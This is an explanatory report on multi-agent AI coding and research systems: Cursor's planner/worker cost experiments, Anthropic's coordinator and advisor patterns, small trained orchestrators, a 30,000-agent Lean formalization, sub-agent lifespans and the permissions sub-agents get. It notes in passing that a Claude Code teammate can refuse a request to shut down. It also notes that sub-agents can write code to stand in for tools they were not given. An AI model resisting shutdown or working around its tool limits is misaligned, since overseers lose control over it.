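Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own inexpensive coding model. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 ($5,153) and Fable 5 ($20,057) without a cheaper model, but graded those runs only informally.

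Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and more than 90% in most. The GPT-5.5 planners cost only $264 more than the Opus planners, so the workers account for 97% of the $9,226 difference between the two runs. The Decoder attributes the difference in worker costs almost entirely to Composer's low price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. But the same article reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus mix used 2.6 billion. GPT-5.5's workers therefore used at least about 10 billion tokens, nearly four times the total for the Opus mix. Price explains only part of the difference, and the rest may come from how GPT-5.5 planned, how it worked, or both.

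The Fable 5 mix cost $895 more than the Opus mix because its workers used several times as many tokens. Fable 5 itself costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so many fewer tokens for planning that its own bill was slightly lower. Lin doesn't say why the workers used more. Shorter plans may have left them more to figure out, and the finished program was also about twice as long, at 9,908 lines of core code against 4,645. Two runs can also differ this much by chance. A coordinator's own bill is a poor measure of what it adds to the total cost, because its plans determine how much work the sub-agents do.

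Lin concludes that a large task needs a frontier model at only a few moments, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions, and that cheaper models can then follow explicit instructions. The experiment fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it, because Cursor never tried Composer 2.5 as the planner. If Composer had also reached 100% in both roles, the frontier planner would have been unnecessary. Grok 4.5 filled both roles for only $589 more than the cheapest mix, so it is a partial counterexample to the idea that a team needs two models.

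The test can't rank the mixes by quality either, because all four reached the maximum score. It covers one famous program, whose public source code the models had probably seen in training. Cursor also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells both the agent system and Composer 2.5. SpaceX recently bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model too. Lin says the company would like to test every pairing of planner and worker.

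### The same models in an older harness

Cursor ran each mix in two harnesses, the new one and the one it had used earlier in 2026 to build a web browser. The harness affected the scores more than the mix of models did. With the new harness, the four mixes were within 12 points of each other after four hours. With the old one, scores ranged from 11% to 77%, and every mix scored lower than it did with the new one.

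The two runs with Grok 4.5 differed most clearly. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, and a merge conflict happens when two agents change the same part of a file in incompatible ways.

| Grok 4.5 in both roles | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | under 1,000 in four hours |
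| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

Most of the old run's commits were agents overwriting and repairing each other's work, so its 70 times greater activity didn't mean it was 70 times as productive. The conflicts were still accelerating when Cursor stopped the run. The old harness also produced much longer programs. With Fable 5 planning, both harnesses eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of core code and the new one used 9,908.

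Many of the conflicts began with the planners. Two planners with no information about each other would build the same thing in different ways, which Cursor calls split-brain design. The old Grok run, for example, produced three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries. Yan described the same problem with sub-agents, one level lower in the tree. Cursor fixed it by changing the prompt, which now requires planners to make the design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and to check that no two branches of the tree decide the same question.

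Even planners that knew about each other could repeatedly undo each other's changes to a file. Agents now record decisions in shared design documents, and any code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document. The compiler checks these references. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the result reaches the affected code through the references.

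Workers were also bad at resolving their own merge conflicts. They tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, so Cursor gave the job to a neutral agent. Conflicts were most common in very large files that many agents kept adding to. A worker can now flag such a file, and the harness blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller ones.

One failure occurred because agents have learned from working with people not to change the core of a program, even when it needs changing. Cursor now lets an agent make a small change to core code outside its assignment if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that gets an error finds the comment and updates its own part.

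Cursor also added several kinds of review. One reviewer reads a worker's whole transcript, another only what the worker produced, and a third only the resulting code. Some run on different models. No single reviewer caught everything, but their mistakes differed enough that together they caught more. Lin suspects that this contributed a lot to the quality of the runs, and notes that reviewing costs much less than the work it checks. The agents also keep a "Field Guide", a folder of things that surprised them, and the harness loads its index into every new agent. Hundreds of agents saving changes at once overwhelmed Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, so Cursor wrote its own.

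Cursor made all these changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment which ones mattered. The results also depended on how well the harness suited the models. Cursor had wanted to test GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.5, but Sol reacted more strongly to the literal wording of prompts and fell into runaway loops that no other model produced. Lin's team had no time to adjust the prompts, so they used GPT-5.5 instead. A stronger model can therefore do badly in either role if the instructions were written for other models.

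### Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5

Anthropic has tested the same division of labour on web research, where most tokens go into reading pages. In *Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026), a team of agents had to find the entrance fee and reservation rules for each of the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States, and verify all twenty facts on the parks' official pages. The coordinator ran on Fable 5, had no web tools, and wrote a brief for each park. Sub-agents running on the cheaper Sonnet 5 searched, read and reported back.

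For comparison, a single Fable 5 agent answered the same question with the same web tools. Abrams told it to confirm each fact with two separate page visits, so that it would read about as much as the team. The single agent cost roughly 2.5 times as much as the team and took roughly 3 times as long. Sub-agents accounted for 84% to 98% of the team's input tokens.

Without the instruction to check everything twice, Fable 5 read one source per fact and cost less than the team, so someone satisfied with one official source would save money by using Fable 5 alone. Dividing the work into smaller briefs raised the team's cost, because each new sub-agent has a fixed set-up cost.

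Before any research began, the team and the single agent each listed the ten largest parks from memory and wrongly included Kings Canyon, which is twelfth, instead of Great Smoky Mountains. The team's sub-agents then carefully verified facts about the wrong park. A strong coordinator's errors are damaging in this arrangement because sub-agents with narrow briefs aren't asked to check the list.

Abrams expected a smaller advantage on questions like those in BrowseComp, where a strong model's sense of where to search helps more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic's developer team found that a Fable 5 coordinator with Sonnet 5 sub-agents kept 96% of Fable 5's BrowseComp performance at 46% of the cost. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration* gives the underlying figures as 86.8% at $18.53 per problem for the combination and 90.8% at $40.56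 for Fable 5 alone.

Keeping 96% of the score still means over two-fifths more wrong answers, as their share rises from 9.2% to 13.2%. Using Fable 5 for everything costs an extra $22.03 per problem and solves 4 more problems in every 100, so each additional correct answer costs about $550. That might be worth paying for a law firm but probably not for a student.

On an easier set of questions, BrowseComp200, adding Sonnet 5 sub-agents raised the cost by 60% instead of lowering it, and the results did not improve. Claude Fast reports this from experiments by Lance Martin, an engineer at Anthropic. Each question required reading about 370,000 tokens, compared with 31 million on the full benchmark. Claude Fast sells a kit for this kind of orchestration, so it had little reason to exaggerate the loss, but the result comes from one engineer's experiments, not an official benchmark.

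Claude Fast explains the reversal by the cost of hand-offs. Suppose a coordinator writes a brief of 2,000 tokens and a sub-agent returns a report of the same length. At July 2026 prices, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Sonnet 5 cost $2 and $10. The exchange then costs:

- $0.10 for Fable 5 to write the brief
- $0.004 for Sonnet 5 to read it
- $0.02 for Sonnet 5 to write the report
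- $0.02 for Fable 5 to read it

The hand-off costs $0.144 in total. Having Sonnet 5 read instead of Fable 5 saves $8 per million tokens, so the hand-off pays for itself after 18,000 tokens of reading. That is far below the 370,000 tokens in BrowseComp200, so the messages alone can't explain a 60% increase in cost. Other costs must have contributed, such as sub-agents reading the same pages.

Delegation probably also adds cost when a sub-agent needs background that the coordinator has already cached. Under the cache prices that Abrams lists, storing new text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and rereading it costs a tenth of the normal price. Loading background into a new Sonnet 5 sub-agent therefore costs $2.50 per million tokens, while rereading it with Fable 5 would cost $1. Delegation still saves money on pages that no agent has read yet.

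A sub-agent on a different model can't avoid this by using the coordinator's cache. Martin (2026) explains in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that agents can share a cache only if they use the same model and effort setting and their prompts begin with identical text. The coordinator can also lose its cache while it waits, because caches expire after five minutes by default.

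Price changes have since reduced the savings from mixing models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newest version at $8 and $40 per million input and output tokens, and Sonnet 5's introductory price was due to end in August, raising it to $3 and $15. At these prices, Fable's input tokens cost 2.7 times as much as Sonnet's, down from five times. In the example at the start of this section, a team with cheap sub-agents would then cost 44% of the original instead of 28%. Rereading cached text costs $0.20 per million tokens on Fable 5.2. If Sonnet 5's cache still costs a tenth of its input price, the same reading costs $0.30 there, which makes the stronger model cheaper for cached text.

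A price list also doesn't show how many tokens a model will need. Martin advises developers to try a stronger model at low effort, since it can cost less than a weaker one at high effort. On one coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. But in Martin's customer-support example, the cheaper model was better value. Sonnet 5 initially handled 88.9% of the practice tickets correctly, compared with 98.9% for Opus 5. After Claude Code read the failures and added rules to the prompt, Sonnet also reached 98.9%, at 1 cent per ticket instead of 2.6. This supports Lin's view that cheap models can do well once a person or a stronger model has removed the ambiguity.

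Some users let the strong model decide which work to delegate. In Willison's (2026) setup, Fable hands substantial coding tasks to Sonnet and trivial edits to Haiku, then reviews the results. It keeps design, auditing and other work that depends on judgement. Willison found that this used up his Fable allowance more slowly, though he didn't measure whether the quality changed.

Abrams warns against delegating material that needs expert judgement. If a cheaper model summarises a contract and leaves out its one unusual clause, the coordinator cannot detect the omission from the summary. In such cases the strongest model has to read the document itself. Users who care more about performance than cost can also use a strong model in every role. Agentpedia reports that a multi-agent version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached 93.3% on BrowseComp, above both of the Fable 5 results, although the difference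 could come from the model or the harness as well as from the use of multiple agents.

### A small coordinator over stronger models

In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), Su, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia tested whether coordination requires the most intelligence by putting a small model in charge of larger ones. They trained Orchestrator-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer questions using web search, a code interpreter and other models, including GPT-5. In each of up to 50 turns, the orchestrator generates reasoning about what is missing, calls one tool or model, and receives the reply.

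They trained the coordinator using reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, low cost, speed and respect for the user's preferences about tools. A wrong answer gets no reward, however cheap it is. For cost, the cheapest of all the attempts at a task, right or wrong, scores 1, the most expensive scores 0, and the others fall in between. The reward for a correct attempt is the sum of its scores, each weighted by how much the user cares about it. The training program also changed the available tools and their prices from task to task, so the coordinator couldn't just memorise which model to call.

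Su and colleagues compared it with larger models that they prompted to coordinate but did not train. Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult questions from many academic fields, FRAMES tests factual reasoning, and τ²-Bench tests whether agents use the right software functions. The costs are averages over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

| Coordinator | Can call other models? | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
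|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2¢ |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5¢ |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | Yes | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6¢ |
| Orchestrator-8B | Yes | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2¢ |

GPT-5 did much worse as a coordinator than with only basic tools, because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-8B, the small model that became Orchestrator-8B, relied heavily on GPT-5 and scored higher even before training, apparently mainly because it delegated to a better model. Training made it more selective. On τ²-Bench, it called GPT-5 in only about 40% of the steps and still beat an agent that used GPT-5 for every step.

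These results show that the best model doesn't always have to lead, but they don't show that a team can do without it. When Su and colleagues replaced GPT-5 and the other models their coordinator called with ones it had never used, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1% to 22.0%. The score therefore depended heavily on which models the coordinator could call. It still beat every other coordinator they tried with the new set, so it had learned something general about choosing tools.

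The comparison with GPT-5 also somewhat favours the small model. Su and colleagues trained only their own coordinator, and GPT-5 might have stopped overusing GPT-5-mini if it had received the same training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scores 84.2% on τ²-Bench, above Orchestrator-8B's 80.2%, but Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce OpenAI's figure and used their own result of 77.7%.

The kind of coordination also matters. Orchestrator-8B mostly decides which tool or model to call next on a question that fits in one conversation, and Uno-Orchestra's small coordinator gained much of its advantage from choosing workers well. A planner in Cursor's system, by contrast, has to decide how to structure a database before any code exists, and a bad decision can affect hundreds of agents. None of the small trained coordinators has been tested on a job like that in published work. Their advantage also doesn't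 extend to every task that needs delegation, since AOrchestra's small coordinator stayed well behind a larger one even after training.

### A cheap agent that asks for advice

A strong model can also advise without being in charge. In April 2026, Anthropic released a tool that lets an agent running on a cheaper model consult a stronger one. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes this as the reverse of the usual pattern, in which a larger model delegates to smaller ones. The cheaper model, called the executor, carries out the whole task and decides when to consult the stronger model, called the adviser. The adviser can reply with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, but it can't use tools or write the answer that the user sees.

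According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the executor sends an empty request, and the server gives the adviser the entire conversation, including every tool result. This satisfies Yan's principle of sharing full histories and removes the problem of a coordinator leaving something out. The adviser typically returns only 400 to 700 tokens of advice, and the executor produces the rest at its lower price. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the working model calls the adviser in situations such as when it is about to commit to an approach, when the same error keeps recurring, or when it is about to declare a task finished.

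On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, The Decoder reports that Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its adviser reached about 92% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the cost, consulting Fable about once per task. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* gives the same cost and describes the score as within 10% of Fable's. The coordinator arrangement kept more of Fable's performance for less money on BrowseComp, but the benchmarks are too different to show which arrangement is better. BrowseComp tests web research, which involves a lot of separate reading that a coordinator can hand out, while fixing a bug often depends on one continuous line of work, which an adviser leaves intact.

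Much weaker models can benefit more from advice. Product Hunt's *Claude Advisor tool* lists Anthropic's April results, in which Haiku's BrowseComp score rose from 19.7% to 41.2% with Opus as its adviser. Haiku and Opus together cost 85% less than Sonnet alone. On a software benchmark, adding Opus as an adviser raised Sonnet's score by 2.7 points and lowered the cost per task by 11.9%, presumably because the advice kept Sonnet from pursuing approaches that would have failed.

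The timing of consultations affects how much they help. Anthropic found that a short reminder to consult the adviser raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7 points, because Haiku often didn't consult it otherwise. But a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points when executors would normally have waited until at least their seventh. The adviser has little evidence to work with that early, and an early consultation can replace a more useful one later.

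One of Martin's experiments, which Claude Fast describes, also casts doubt on the idea that a strong model should do its thinking at the start. Sonnet 5 with advice from Fable 5 achieved about 90% of the improvement that Fable achieved alone, for about 34% of the token cost. Yet the ideas Fable initially ranked highest tended to do worse than those it ranked lower. Its later advice helped much more. Sonnet kept making small improvements to one approach, and Fable's checks prompted it to reconsider its priorities.

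Cursor's planners can also revise their plans as workers report back, so the experiment is not direct evidence against them. It does count against a cheaper design in which a strong model writes one detailed plan and has no further role. Lin includes both the initial division of the task and later trade-offs among the moments that need a frontier model, and many of those trade-offs appear only after work has begun.

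Anthropic says that the adviser helps less as the executor's ability approaches its own, and that the arrangement does not suit simple questions, which need no plan, or tasks in which every step requires the stronger model. In its tests, the reminder that helped Haiku had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's pass rate.

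## How long do sub-agents last, and what outlives them?

A team can run its sub-agents on the strongest model available and still close each one after a few minutes. Which of two sub-agents lasts longer can depend on whether lifespan is measured in hours, steps or tokens. Suppose one sub-agent starts a slow test suite, waits two hours and reports the result, while another makes 100 quick searches in ten minutes. The first runs for more hours, but the second takes more steps and probably uses more tokens, since it rereads its context at every step.

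What a sub-agent learned can outlast it. Its context is lost when the instance ends, but the files it changed and the report it returned remain, and the harness may have saved a transcript. A new instance of the same model is just as capable and lacks only the details of the job. If the old instance recorded those details where the new one will look, the team loses little.

### From one answer to many sessions

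Kimi's swarm discards its sub-agents soonest. According to *Kimi K2.5*, the coordinator has two tools. One defines a type of sub-agent by giving it a name and a standing prompt, and the other launches an agent of that type on a task. The agent returns a single message when it finishes. The coordinator can reuse the definition, but it launches a new agent for each task.

In one demonstration, the coordinator had to build a web page about a 24-hour video game playthrough split across 32 files. It started a sub-agent for each file, and each saved its analysis to disk. After reading the analyses, the coordinator started nine new sub-agents to cut clips of the main scenes. The one that cut ten seconds from the prologue was given the file name, start time and command format in its brief, so it didn't need to have watched the video. Moonshot AI tells users to continue in single-agent mode once a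 swarm has delivered its files, so the whole team lasts only as long as the task.

Claude Code also creates a new instance for each delegation, but its coordinator can resume most finished sub-agents. Anthropic lists two built-in types, one for exploring code and one for planning, that can finish without returning the ID needed to resume them. A sub-agent that reaches its turn limit returns output marked as partial, and the coordinator can tell it to continue. OpenAI's multi-agent feature also lets a coordinator give a finished sub-agent another task.

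A resumable sub-agent can retain details longer than its coordinator does. When the main conversation gets too long, Claude Code compacts it, which shortens the history but loses some detail. Sub-agents' transcripts are in separate files, so compacting the main conversation doesn't affect them. A coordinator that no longer has the reasons for a decision could get them from the sub-agent that made it.

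A teammate lasts longer still, usually for a whole working session. In Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the lead creates a shared task list, and a teammate that finishes one task claims the next one that isn't waiting on other work. Anthropic suggests five or six tasks per teammate. Idle teammates stay open. The lead can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate can refuse and explain why.

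The lead keeps its role for the whole session and can't transfer it to a teammate. If the user closes the session and resumes it later, the lead comes back, but teammates that ran inside its terminal, as they do by default, do not. The lead may then send messages to teammates that no longer exist. The task list remains on disk, so new teammates can see which tasks are left, but they don't have what the old ones had learned about the code.

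In Claude Code, a developer can give a type of sub-agent its own memory directory, where it keeps notes across sessions on things such as the user's corrections and decisions about the project. The harness adds the first 200 lines of the main notes file, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less, to the prompt of every new instance. A code reviewer starting its fortieth review is therefore a new instance with notes from the previous 39. Anthropic recommends keeping the directory with the project so that colleagues can share it through version control.

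Some of Anthropic's own agents have lasting jobs maintaining a codebase, such as sorting feedback or reviewing changes. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes how each of these agents owns a task and works on its own schedule, while people and agents share message threads so that anyone can continue another's work. This arrangement can last for months even if no single instance does, because the role description and the threads carry over.

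### Thirty thousand agents and one textbook

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used short-lived agents to translate a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. In one week, 30,046 agents running on Claude 4.5 Opus produced about 130,000 lines of Lean and 5,900 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like), including all 340 target results.

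That is roughly four lines of final code per agent. The average is low partly because 45% of the agents were reviewers, who didn't write the code they judged. About 3,500 agents got their work merged into the project, an average of 37 lines each. The team also lost about 6,100 agents to restarts and technical faults, and those agents used more than half of all the tokens.

A turn here is one reply from the model, usually with a tool call. The last column shows the typical size of an agent's context, calculated by dividing the tokens an average agent read by its number of turns.

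| Role | Agents | Average turns | Average context in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover: proves one theorem | 8,704 | 50 | 57,000 |
| Maintainer: works on one reported problem | 6,467 | 126 | 55,000 |
| Mathematical reviewer | 6,797 | 22 | 25,000 |
| Engineering reviewer | 6,805 | 13 | 18,000 |
| Scanner: looks for problems across the whole project | 307 | 235 | 61,000 |

The harness started about 180 agents an hour. If, for example, 200 were active at any time, the average agent lasted a little over an hour. Agents were short-lived mainly because their tasks were small. Each had a limit of 128 to 512 turns, but only 11 ended by reaching it. Nearly 1,000 ended after ten rounds of review without approval, and about 4,700 reported that other work had to come first.

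Gloeckle and colleagues had first tried a conventional hierarchy. One agent wrote out all the definitions and theorem statements, started a sub-agent for each proof, supervised them and merged the results. This worked for simple papers and single chapters, but the design couldn't handle enough context for anything larger. In the final system, an ordinary program assigned the jobs, and the agents passed work to each other through a shared code repository:

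1. A "sketcher" agent takes a chapter and writes its definitions and theorems in Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" instead of each proof.
2. A prover takes a theorem, works on its own copy of the project and submits a proof.
3. One reviewer checks that the mathematics matches the book, and another checks the quality of the code.
4. If both approve and the whole project still compiles, the harness merges the proof. If they ask for changes, the same prover gets their comments and revises its work.
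5. An agent that finds a wider problem describes it in a short text file in a shared folder. A maintainer later gets that file as its assignment.

The maintainer never needs to contact the agent that found the problem, and that agent has usually ended by then. Agents could use these files to pass on large jobs, such as replacing a placeholder definition with the real one and repairing every proof that depended on it.

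But the repository didn't stop agents from repeating each other's work. Agents defined the same mathematical object, an N-partition, in three chapters. Other agents later wrote a shared definition and switched two of the three files to it. The third file had 8,000 lines of code built around its own definition, so they kept that definition and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

A harder case was the Bender–Knuth involution, a procedure the book takes five pages to define and justify. Agents wrote two definitions that disagreed, and both were wrong. Provers proved lemmas that held for a wrong definition. When a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples but didn't trace the problem to its source. The evidence was all in the repository, but no agent put it together. Gloeckle and colleagues partly blame their own prompts, which stressed progress on proofs, and reviewers that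 resisted changes to existing code. Keeping the agents running longer might therefore not have helped on its own.

Shared records can also preserve mistakes. The book mentions some theorems without proving them, and agents had instructions not to prove them either. If one agent wrote such a theorem into the project without marking it as cited, later provers saw only a missing proof and started working on it. One group began developing a theory to prove a formula for counting domino tilings. The list of reported problems also filled with outdated entries, although 550 agents had the job of closing resolved ones. A few times, the researchers paused the run and had separate agents write a detailed report on what was blocking each target. After these agents cleaned up the list and worked out which tasks depended on which, more of the submissions succeeded.

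### Is the coordinator the longer-lived role?

A coordinator seems bound to last longer than its sub-agents, since it has to exist before the first and after the last, but Kimi's step limits complicate this. A step is a tool call or another interaction with the environment.

| Benchmark | Coordinator's limit | Limit for each sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15 steps | 100 steps |
| WideSearch | 100 steps | 100 steps |
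| Moonshot's in-house test | 100 steps | 50 steps |

On BrowseComp, a sub-agent may take more than six times as many steps as the agent that started it, but the coordinator still runs longer in clock time. If it starts four groups of sub-agents in sequence, and the slowest in each group takes 80 steps, the coordinator stays open for 320 sub-agent steps, mostly waiting, and takes only four or five steps of its own. On Moonshot's in-house test, the coordinator may take more steps than any one sub-agent, perhaps because it has more results to combine.

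These are limits, not averages, and Moonshot doesn't explain why it chose them. For the newer Kimi K2.6, Moonshot describes a main agent that oversees 15 steps while up to 300 sub-agents take up to a combined 4,000. If a run reached both limits, the sub-agents would average about 13 steps each, slightly fewer than the main agent.

In the textbook project, the long-lived role belonged to a program that could not lose information, rather than to a model instance. The program assigned the jobs, and the repository stored the state of the work. Even a coordinator that runs for days may have only a summary of its first day, so the team's continuity can depend more on its files than on any model instance.

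### Why a 12-hour task isn't a 12-hour lifetime

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

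METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon in January 2026, at about five hours. She also reports that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5 wrote the textbook's proofs, so Gloeckle and colleagues were using a frontier model for short-lived agents.

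By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models are still weaker at judgement than at coding. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

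Individual time horizon estimates are rough. In ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a systematic error in human completion times as large as the usual difference between people moves a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly changes the rate at which horizons double. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

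Horizons in everyday work may also be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons inside the two companies.

Even an exact horizon would not show how long an agent lasts, because METR's figures measure how hard a task is. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent that works four times as fast would need three hours for a task that takes a person 12 hours. METR also counts only work that can't easily be split. It treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so a large team can do years of human work without any instance lasting a day. A harness can also give a model tasks far below its horizon. For example, Opus 4.5's engineering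 reviewers averaged 13 turns.

A longer horizon lets a coordinator hand over bigger jobs in one piece. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Ending the instance halfway through would lose much of that knowledge, so better models are most likely to lead to longer-lived sub-agents on tasks like this.

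### What shortens and lengthens a lifetime

A short-lived agent has a cleaner context. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* gives the example of a testing agent whose context contains only testing, not the three-hour planning discussion that came before. Old context can also mislead an agent. In Lyu and colleagues' long programming runs, new sessions at first made faster progress than resumed ones.

Restarts are easy, too. Claude Code runs at most 20 sub-agents at once by default but has no limit on how many a session can start in total. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and is equally likely to fail in each hour, so that it completes a task of *t* hours with probability

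2^(−*t*/10).

If an instance succeeds at a ten-hour task half the time and the team discovers failures only at the end, the task takes two attempts on average, or 20 hours of work. If the coordinator can divide the task into ten one-hour pieces and check each one, each piece succeeds 93% of the time and the average total falls to 10.7 hours. Many failures are less random than this calculation assumes. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third, so retrying helps only with the rest.

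Keeping an instance also means paying to read its history again, while replacing it means paying to learn the job again. Suppose a finished sub-agent has a context of 150,000 tokens, and the coordinator has a follow-up that would take it *n* steps. A new sub-agent could manage with 40,000 tokens but would need 15 extra steps to find its way around the code. As in the earlier example, storing new text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and rereading stored text costs a tenth. Ignoring output and any growth in context, the costs in normally priced tokens are:

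- Resumed sub-agent: 15,000*n*
- New sub-agent: 50,000 + 4,000(*n* + 14) = 106,000 + 4,000*n*

Resuming is cheaper if the follow-up takes nine steps or fewer and the old context is still in the provider's cache, which lasts five minutes by default for a Claude Code teammate. After that, the first step must store all 150,000 tokens again, and resuming costs 172,500 + 15,000*n*. A new sub-agent is then cheaper for a follow-up of any length. Users can extend the cache to an hour, but storing text then costs more.

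If the new agent needed 60 extra steps instead of 15, resuming the old one would be cheaper for up to 25 steps with a warm cache. Relearning a job can be expensive in large projects. In the textbook run, agents read about 148 tokens for every one they wrote, and reading accounted for about $86,000 of the estimated $100,000 cost. Much of that reading was the same context resent at each turn, but every new agent also had to learn how the project worked. A new sub-agent also takes time to gather context, so Anthropic advises keeping quick changes in the main conversation.

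Better memory can lengthen or shorten a sub-agent's lifetime. Claude Code now compacts a sub-agent's context automatically as it fills up, so a full window no longer has to end the instance. Good notes kept outside the instance make it easier to replace. Cursor's swarm has its Field Guide for such notes, and the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had a shared database. In both cases, the agent that continues the job works from a shortened record.

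When agents can run reliably for longer, there is one less reason to stop them early, but they can also go further in the wrong direction before anyone notices. Anthropic therefore advises against giving teammates tasks so large that they work too long without checking in, or so small that the effort of coordination outweighs the benefit.

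## How much freedom do sub-agents get, and has it grown?

How often a sub-agent needs to check in depends on which decisions it may make on its own. A harness can grant or withhold permission for each kind of decision separately. Suppose a coordinator asks a sub-agent to find out why some users can't log in. The sub-agent will usually be free to choose its method, such as whether to read the error logs first or try to reproduce the fault. It may or may not be free to choose its tools, ask for a different brief, start its own sub-agents, message the agent working on the sign-up page, or stop when the search seems hopeless.

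### What current products allow

| Permission | A tighter setting | A looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | OpenAI's sample code explorer for Codex only reads files, and proposes fixes only if the parent agent asks | One of Osmani's "feature leads" gets a brief such as "Build the search feature" and plans the rest |
| Choosing tools | A developer removes the tools for changing files from a Claude Code sub-agent | A Claude Code sub-agent inherits most of its coordinator's tools |
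| Asking for changes | A Claude Code sub-agent has no tool for asking the user questions | A Claude Code teammate can message other agents while it works |
| Starting sub-agents | Managed Agents allows one layer, so sub-agents can't start any | Claude Code allows three layers by default, and OpenAI's multi-agent feature sets no fixed limit |
| Messaging others | An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent returns its result to its coordinator | Claude Code teammates message each other directly |
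| Stopping | An OpenAI coordinator can interrupt a running sub-agent | A Claude Code teammate can refuse a request to shut down and explain why |

Sub-agents get the most freedom in choosing their methods, since specifying every step would take the coordinator nearly as much work as doing the task itself. Cursor's workers may also make small changes outside their assignment if they explain them.

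Sub-agents have less freedom over their tools. A sub-agent can choose which of its tools to use, but the developer or the coordinator decides which tools it gets. This limit matters less for a sub-agent that can run commands, because it can often write a short program to replace a missing tool.

Spawn depth limits how large a tree can grow without anyone planning its size. If every agent starts *b* sub-agents and the harness allows *d* layers, the total is

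*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*.

If each agent creates five sub-agents, one layer gives a total of 5 sub-agents, two give 30 and three give 155. Claude Code's default limit of 20 sub-agents at once would keep most of the 155 from running at the same time, but all of them could still run eventually.

How deeply a product lets sub-agents nest is weak evidence of what its models can do. Claude Code and Managed Agents set different limits for the same models, probably for reasons of cost and control.

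Sub-agents have gained permissions since mid-2025. At that time, Claude Code's sub-agents mostly answered questions while the main agent waited, and the lead agent in Anthropic's research system couldn't redirect its sub-agents once they had started. Claude Code's sub-agents can now work in parallel and delegate work themselves, and an OpenAI coordinator can send new information to a running sub-agent. Models improved a lot over the same period, but developers also rewrote the harnesses, so the timing alone doesn't show that better models caused the change.

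Sub-agents' freedom to ask for changes to their brief has grown less than their other permissions. If an ordinary Claude Code sub-agent turns out to need a different brief, it has to end its turn and say so in its result. The coordinator can then resume it with further instructions or start another.

### A sub-agent that can ask for a new brief

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, describe a system called PORCHESTRA that lets a sub-agent ask for changes in the middle of its work. They reason that the sub-agent is the first to meet an obstacle, so it is well placed to notice that its brief or its tools don't fit. The process has six steps, shown here with an invented example:

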